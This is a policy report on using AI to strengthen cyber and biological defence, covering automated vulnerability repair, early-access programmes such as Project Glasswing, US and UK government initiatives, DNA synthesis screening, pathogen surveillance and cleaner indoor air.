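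OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59% of the tasks with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and Claude Code solved 57% with Claude Opus 4.8. Team Atlanta's system solved 48%, even with up to four times the budget per task, while Trail of Bits' system solved 43% and Theori's solved 30%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to designs that suited weaker models. For example, one component of Team Atlanta's system limits each repair to a single function. Such a rule kept older models on track but now prevents better ones from fixing the cause.

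Specialised designs can still help if engineers build them around current models. In *ExploreRepair* (2026), three agents investigate a flaw separately and further agents combine their work. With a small GPT-5.6 model, this design scored 39.6%, against 34.3% for Codex. The gap was much larger with a DeepSeek model (71.6% against 43.8%).

Automatic repair is still unreliable. The best agents in Shen and colleagues' test stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks but solved fewer than 60%, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task barely helped. In *SecProbe* (2026), which used 353 tasks and a strict standard, no agent passed more than 30%. Both tests used models from around mid-2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

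### What the prize caused

The prize probably brought automatic repair forward by months rather than years. In 2025 the contest systems could repair flaws that a general agent couldn't, but within about a year general agents outperformed them. Team Atlanta found in its own tests that the choice of model mattered more than the software around it. Companies were also working on the problem on their own. Google built its own test system in 2024, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark as later private systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding flaws. The contest may have encouraged some of this work, since all three companies supported the contest, but they had strong commercial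 reasons to improve their models at coding anyway.

The prizes were expensive if judged only by the number of flaws found. DARPA budgeted $29.5 million for them, and by March 2026 the final and the follow-up scheme had found about 100 real flaws. That is around $300,000 per flaw, although the figure falls as the teams find more. Some of these flaws would have been found without the contest.

There is a stronger case that the competition made a difference where companies had less reason to act themselves. The published systems let outsiders see how such tools work, while CodeMender and Aardvark are proprietary. The planted flaws, with results checked by hand, gave researchers a common test. Xu and colleagues used 19 of them to compare four designs, and found that Claude Code repaired 16 while the best specialised design repaired 13. The contest also brought together teams that still send repairs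 to projects that could never have hired them. Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching a large codebase with Claude, so cheaper open tools could still be useful. However, Trail of Bits makes one of those tools, and general models are also getting cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future contests enter simple systems of their own to show how much the competitors add. They also propose a separate track with tight limits on computing power, which would have revealed the dependence on 20 virtual machines before DARPA awarded the prizes.

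The division of the money should also change. The $1.4 million for real-world use was less than 5% of the main prize budget, and DARPA added it only when it announced the winners. As general models get better at repairing software, the scarce resources are maintainers' time and the willingness of hospitals and utilities to install the repairs. A follow-up prize could pay teams when a maintainer accepts their repair, and pay maintainers for reviewing repairs, whether or not the repairs are correct.

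## Can defenders get powerful AI before attackers do?

General-purpose models have overtaken the specialised systems built for DARPA's contest, so the companies that make these models can now influence who benefits from them first. They can give trusted defenders early access to a capable model before its general release.

The process starts when a developer discovers in testing that a new model can find and exploit software flaws that earlier models missed. The developer at first gives the model only to a limited group, such as the makers of operating systems and web browsers. They run it on their own software, check which of the flaws it reports are real, and send out fixes as updates. Meanwhile, the developer works on safeguards against misuse. Once it releases the model more widely, or a rival releases one as good, attackers should find fewer flaws left to exploit.

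Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and get the update installed before attackers exploit it. Even if defenders find the flaw first, attackers can still use it against any system that hasn't been updated.

### How long is the head start?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

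Toner thinks a government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few huge computing clusters, because training the best model keeps getting more expensive. But any given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, as Bernardi and colleagues also argued. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

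Toner therefore opposes trying to restrict such abilities forever, but supports short delays. A government can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide release or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Much of the preparation, such as training a water company's staff or planning how to recover from a large attack, doesn't need AI. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, because someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any warning.

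Falling costs are one reason the buffer can be short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hacking campaign that needs £1 million of model use today would need about £77,000 of it after one year and £5,900 after two.

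A low price alone doesn't give attackers access, since a company can sell a cheap model that refuses to help them. The buffer ends when somebody releases a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier.

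For hacking, the gap appears to be shorter. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. However, both open models matched systems older than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would make the jump to Mythos Preview's level. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

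### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

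The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At a partner bank, the newer model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

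In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It also released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way of sharing a model, in which people use its results without talking to it. A security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only suggested repairs, so a customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. In October Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers for vetted security professionals.

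Early access doesn't have to end on a single release date. A developer can give a few organisations the full model, share its defensive results with many more, and offer the public a version that blocks harmful uses. This only works while the developer controls the model, and it doesn't protect against an equally capable open model.

### Finding is faster than repairing

Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, and six outside security firms check many of the findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard.

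| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks its count misses some fixes. But the company also says several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

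The backlog has been growing. Almost five months after the launch, the dashboard showed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had added another 11,813 possible flaws and maintainers had completed another 208 repairs, or one for every 57 new possible flaws.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but his objections rest on Anthropic's own data. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 repairs when its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws had repairs before Anthropic reported them. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) also complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost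 nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. These criticisms show that the headline count of serious flaws is unreliable. The case that the model finds real ones still holds, because the outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed and Mozilla repaired hundreds.

Mozilla could act on what it found because it owns its code and pays engineers to repair it. By contrast, a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may receive forty reports at once, each of which takes hours to understand. Anthropic saw the same advantage in its business customers, who used an older public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could do this mostly because they were working on their own code. The company has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help to secure open-source projects. The credits can pay for AI that drafts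 repairs, but not for the time volunteers need to decide whether to accept them.

A finished repair still has to reach the people who use the software. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Publishing a repair also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had watched an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw became public.

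These delays can use up almost the whole buffer. Suppose an open model matches a restricted one after five months, or about 150 days. By convention, a maintainer has 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it. If the maintainer needs all 90 and a company then takes the median 43 days to install the update, 17 days remain to find the flaw and check that it is real. Some of the slower half of installations would take longer than the 150 days even if the maintainer had the report on the first day.

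### The American order

President Trump made early access federal policy on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who get it before the public does. Developers may also work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

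The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". It sets no budget for this and only has officials check whether existing grant programmes have money for AI that detects vulnerabilities. In April, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) had proposed a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for finding and fixing flaws in critical systems.

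*America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days of early access. The White House withdrew that version hours before its planned signing in May, reportedly because of objections that it could hinder American AI leadership. Thirty days is less than the median time companies took to install a single critical patch. That period may be enough to test a model, warn the owners of the most exposed systems and begin repairs, but most of the work would have to continue after the trusted partners also had the model.

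The think tank mainly complains that federal agencies buy technology too slowly to use even this window. If every new model needs its own security approval, the model may be public before an agency can switch it on. The think tank recommends extending a method that some agencies already use for software, in which approval continues through updates as long as monitoring finds no problem. It wants access to start with small vetted teams at bodies such as the NSA and CISA, because a model or a list of unrepaired flaws could leak through any additional user. Unauthorised users had reportedly already reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems.

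#### What has the clearinghouse done?

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, which the government launched on 14 July. Its job is to collect AI-generated reports, remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and send the most urgent ones to the people who can fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a coordinator that doesn't order companies to fix anything.

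The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse together, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). It receives reports through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, whose coordination centre has worked with software vendors for decades. Removing duplicates is useful because researchers with the same model tend to find the same flaws, and a maintainer may otherwise have to read five reports about one bug.

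There is little public evidence of the clearinghouse's results. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported in August that its value was still unclear a month after launch. The Wiley Rein lawyers described its functions in September but didn't say how many vulnerabilities had been repaired. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon centre didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She advised the government to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

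Other experts questioned whether the clearinghouse should exist. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, argued that industry already did the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Several private groups, including the Linux Foundation, had launched projects to coordinate repairs. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, saw a clearer role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. That seems right, since the government knows more than a volunteer maintainer about which hospitals and power stations foreign hackers are trying to break into.

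A single store of unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to steal, and companies may hesitate to contribute to it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its vulnerabilities. A 2015 law protects some sharing of cyber information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and the Wiley Rein lawyers weren't sure that it fully covered Gold Eagle.

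#### Licensing, secrecy and unequal access

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this, a developer may offer early access because it fears the consequences of refusing.

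Secrecy makes the system harder to judge. Officials have reason to classify tests that reveal which attacks a model can carry out, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework more generally. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law had asked in its review of the order how officials would choose trusted partners. Without published criteria, a regional hospital group can't tell whether it qualifies, and a company's competitors can't tell whether it was chosen on merit or through connections.

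Access is also very unequal. Project Glasswing included about 200 organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's reason for starting with large suppliers is sound, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. For most of its new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

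A rural hospital may not gain much from the model itself. It runs software that other companies wrote, so it usually can't change the code, and it may have only one technician for all its computers. It would benefit more from suppliers who install updates remotely, or from a technician it shares with other hospitals. Giving it a list of 300 new vulnerabilities could make it less secure if the technician spends a week reading the list instead of installing last month's updates.

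### Britain's shield and vulnerability centre

Britain's two new programmes could help organisations that no AI company would choose as partners. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, reports that the £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure. The other programme is the £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV). A small water company could benefit from NERV's searches without buying a model or hiring someone to run it.

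The government hasn't said when the tools will be in use or how far the agents will act without human oversight. The degree of oversight matters because an agent that can disconnect an infected computer in seconds can also disconnect a healthy one that controls a pump. The planned regulatory sandbox might help settle how much freedom such agents should have.

The centre also risks adding to the backlog. According to Stan, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that such tools had already uncovered 500 new flaws in some public bodies. A government can tell its own departments to repair what it finds, but the centre will also look at private companies' systems. It will need a way to get those companies to act, such as direct help for small firms and deadlines for large ones. In America, CISA already tells federal civilian agencies to rank repairs by how likely attackers are to exploit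 each flaw, and its acting director has called for "ruthless prioritization".

### What happened in autumn 2026

Attacks rose while these programmes were starting up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

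These attacks are mixed evidence about early access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that open models were advancing too quickly for restrictions on Mythos to matter. The attacks support part of that argument, because the attackers chose cheap open models and restricting one company's best model did nothing to stop them. But nearly all the attacks used methods that defenders already knew how to block, so they don't show that attackers had gained the abilities that Anthropic was holding back. Defenders may still have had a head start on those abilities. The more immediate problem was that many organisations hadn't taken older precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

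American agencies had trouble too. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in late November an intruder breached some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which took some of them offline. The article doesn't attribute the breach to AI, and the clearinghouse's reports are kept on a different platform. The breach is still awkward for the Treasury, which is asking companies to trust it with information about their vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, the White House had left CISA out of its latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

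#### The PHP emergency

The clearest test of finding flaws before attackers do came from PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and found two critical flaws. The PHP project released emergency repairs on 21 October. But word had leaked early, and website owners feared they could not update before attackers used AI to exploit the flaws. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and several European governments' websites went offline.

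Five days later, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). On that evidence, the defenders did fairly well, because they found the flaws first and repairs were available before any large wave of attacks. But the public lost access to some services for a time, and the leak left almost no head start for anyone who hadn't heard in advance. The case also shows that useful audits don't depend on one company's restricted programme.

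#### When a repair causes the outage

Installing every update immediately is also risky. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to work on patching vulnerabilities. We can't infer from this one case how many of the other outages had the same cause, but it shows why careful organisations test updates before installing them.

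Faster attacks reduce how long that testing should take. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of taking a hospital's records offline, at a cost of £200,000, so the expected cost of installing it immediately is £4,000. Testing would catch the problem but takes ten days, and a successful attack would cost £2 million. If the chance of such an attack is 0.005% a day, the expected cost of waiting is 10 × 0.00005 × £2 million, or £1,000, so the hospital should test first. If AI makes attacks ten times more likely, the expected cost of waiting rises to £10,000, and the hospital should install the update immediately.

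A one-day test would be better still, because it would cut the cost of waiting back to £1,000. Few hospitals could test an update that quickly on their own. A public laboratory could keep working copies of the systems that hospitals use most, test each urgent update on them and publish the result within a day. Every hospital with that system could use the same result.

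## Can public programmes keep biological defence ahead of AI-assisted threats?

Defence against disease depends more than cybersecurity does on measures that are in place before anyone knows which pathogen is coming. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even in an emergency, and people keep infecting each other in the meantime.

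*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into prevention, detection, attribution (finding out who caused an outbreak), readiness and response, and resilience. A state can fund all of them. It can make dangerous material harder to buy by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, look for new pathogens in nasal swabs and sewage, and prepare vaccines and treatments early. It can also clean the air in schools and hospitals, which removes airborne pathogens even if nobody has identified them. Apart from screening and attribution, these measures help just as much against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if nobody ever uses AI to build a biological weapon.

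### How much does AI add to the threat?

Tests of knowledge give the most alarming results. In a proposal for IFP, Simon Grimm describes 322 questions that 57 expert virologists wrote to test advanced skills in their field. Frontier models outperform the vast majority of experts on these questions. But someone who knows the right answer can still contaminate a sample or misjudge what they see in a dish.

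In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. That is about four people compared with five, so the trial could only have detected a large effect on this measure. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

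The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't test trained biologists, who might get more out of a model. Models have improved a great deal since then.

For newer models, the public evidence comes largely from the companies that sell them. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A government could get better evidence by paying for a larger version of the novice trial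 and repeating it every year with current models.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that make the sequence they request and post it to them. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. Screening protects against misuse of AI because even perfect instructions are useless without the physical material. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

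American policy on nucleic acid screening has been unsteady. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding, which President Trump revoked in May 2025. Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan nevertheless called screening a critical safeguard, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out. The White House issued a replacement policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the previous mandatory scheme was withdrawn.

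Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) through an approved screener, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screeners, whereas the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, these machines must refuse any job an approved screener hasn't authorised.

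A researcher who violates the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which relays reporting from the journal *Science*.

#### Who the rules leave out

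The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen them all, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Wang also reports several experts' reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy's vague wording leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines, and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

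Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department regulate the industry. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills early in 2027 into one that covers every supplier. Major American suppliers already support such a law, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that the American market may be valuable enough for foreign suppliers to adopt US rules without a treaty.

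A government could judge the result against the 2030 targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. The targets are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a test order. A malicious buyer would look for the weakest company, so the targets also require that public information not make clear which one that is.

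Screening also has to keep up with AI. It mainly detects similarity to known threats, and AI tools can design proteins that resemble those threats less closely. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that existing screening software missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

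Another approach is to watermark proteins designed by AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind proof of concept that does this without making the proteins work less well. A DNA supplier could use a watermark to identify where a design came from, but would get no warning about designs from a model that doesn't add one.

### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Early detection is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If they double every *d* days, then noticing an outbreak *t* days earlier divides the number of infections at that point by

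2^(t/d).

If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means detecting it three doublings sooner, when there are one eighth as many infections. Officials would face 1,000 infections instead of 8,000, and might still be able to trace most contacts. But if they then waited 12 days for confirmation, the number would reach 8,000 anyway. Funding for detection is therefore of limited use unless officials have the authority and staff to act on a warning.

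Most disease surveillance uses tests that recognise a particular pathogen, so it can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software matches the fragments to known organisms, and researchers can examine those that match nothing. AI could help because there may be billions of fragments a day. One model could pick out unusual sequences, another could predict the proteins they encode, and an AI agent could then select which sequences a human should see.

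Grimm wants the US government to spend up to $100 million a year on such a system. He compares it to the national weather service, which built radars and published the data so that companies could make better forecasts. His plan relies on samples that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its partners mostly collect already, and it has three main parts.

| Samples | Proposed budget | Share of air travellers infected before detection |
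|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44m | 0.015% |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10m | 0.04% |
| Patients' samples that tested negative for known pathogens | $26m | Not given |

If infections double every four days, they take nearly six days to rise from 0.015% to 0.04%. The swabs would therefore give about six days' more warning than the wastewater for any pathogen that both can detect. The two methods cover different pathogens, which is a reason to pay for both.

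These thresholds come from simulations, and they are less early than they may seem, because 0.015% of the American population is about 50,000 infected people. The system would do better if it caught a pathogen in arriving passengers before the pathogen spread widely inside the country.

Real-world results from airports are encouraging, but the task was easier. Wegrzyn, Appiah and colleagues reported in 2022 that the CDC's traveller programme had identified two Omicron subvariants of the Covid-19 virus 7 and 43 days before anyone else in the United States. The programme was looking for variants of a known virus, whereas Grimm's system would have to recognise something new.

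False alarms could also be a problem. If the software flagged 300 unusual sequences a day and the AI agent wrongly passed on 1% of them, officials would get three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. A public trial should therefore report the number of false alarms as well as how quickly the system found a real pathogen.

Hospitals could provide a second source of data, because metagenomics already helps them treat patients. A researcher told The Pathologist that intensive-care doctors use it to judge whether pneumonia comes from infection or inflammation, and that it helped them decide in around 20% of cases. rebuilding.tech's earlier *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* proposed that the US drug regulator update its 2016 draft guidance on such tests. Once hospitals buy the tests for their own patients,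 the state only has to pay for sharing and analysing the data.

Grimm wrote that CDC funding was restricted to tests for particular pathogens, and hoped a planned "Biothreat Radar" would pay for sequencing. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts. A surveillance system needs steadier funding, because its software must process months of ordinary samples to learn what is unusual.

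### Vaccines, treatments and cleaner air

Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) that having vaccines available within 100 days could have averted about 8.3 million deaths. AI can speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but design isn't always the slow part. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing.

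Better design would help more against a virus that scientists understand less well. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that one general model, with some help from specialised biology models, designed proteins for five targets, and at least one protein for each target showed signs of binding. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, so a laboratory would have to make roughly nine to get one that binds. This is a useful start for a treatment, but a protein that binds to a virus may not stop it from infecting cells, and may not be safe for patients.

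A government that wants vaccines sooner can do a lot without better AI. It can pay for prototype vaccines against each major family of viruses, keep factories ready, and sign up hospitals for trials before an outbreak starts. It can also offer advance market commitments for products with no dependable buyer.

Cleaner air works before anyone has even detected an outbreak. Building owners can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air in a room, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate viruses. A standard model of airborne infection puts a person's risk at

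1 − e^(−D),

where *D* is the average dose they breathe in, measured so that a dose of 1 infects about 63% of people. If the air in a room is well mixed, doubling the supply of clean air halves *D*. Suppose each of 30 pupils has a 20% chance of catching an infection in a classroom, which gives a *D* of 0.22. With twice as much clean air, the risk falls to about 10.6%, so three children get infected instead of six. The calculation is the same for any airborne pathogen, including one that somebody designed to resist existing vaccines.

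The effect on a whole outbreak is smaller, because people also infect each other at home and in close conversation. If each case leads to 1.8 others, and half of these infections happen in buildings where cleaner air halves the risk, the number falls to 1.35, which slows the outbreak but doesn't stop it. Evidence from real buildings is mixed. In a randomised trial in four Australian care homes, which Shoubridge and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, respiratory infections were about 9% lower on the main measure with ultraviolet units in shared areas, a difference that could have been due to chance. The case for public money is strongest for larger trials, and then for equipment in schools and hospitals if those trials go well.

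### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The £100 million lab and the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures in Britain's October package make up a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab's mission is to use frontier AI to strengthen biosecurity. It will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

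The lab will be an independent non-profit. The government wants it to work as quickly as a company that combines AI and biology and attract specialists from industry. It also hopes that philanthropists will add to the budget. This structure suits research because people who can do both virology and machine learning are scarce and expensive. But an independent body can't close an airport or order a hospital to send it samples, so the lab will depend on the public agencies in the initiative, which cover human health, animal and plant health, and defence research.

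Its partnership with the medicines regulator may matter as much as its research. The two will prepare for health emergencies and work on how to regulate medicines designed by AI. If regulators agree in advance what evidence they need for these medicines, developers could save months during an outbreak, more than Moderna would have saved by designing its vaccine faster.

The published budget covers only some of the layers of defence. HM Treasury says the £65 million is for surveillance and for countermeasures against "priority pathogens", but those countermeasures may do little against an unexpected pathogen. The sum is in the same range as the cost of one year of Grimm's proposed system, although Britain is smaller and would need to cover fewer airports. Neither of the two budget lines mentions DNA screening or cleaner air, so there is no visible funding for cleaner air, the only measure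 that works against an unknown airborne pathogen from the first day.

The government has also left out facts needed to judge the spending. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years the £100 million would cover. It would come to £25 million a year over four years, but £10 million a year over ten. The lab will have a scientific advisory committee, but the government has not said who will sit on it or what powers it will have.

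#### Relying on companies whose models are part of the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits, model access and technical support instead of cash, so two thirds of the advertised £300 million can't pay for salaries, sequencing machines or clinical trials. The value of the credits also depends on when the lab can use them. If AI costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, work that needs £100 million of credits today would need less than £8 million in a year's time.

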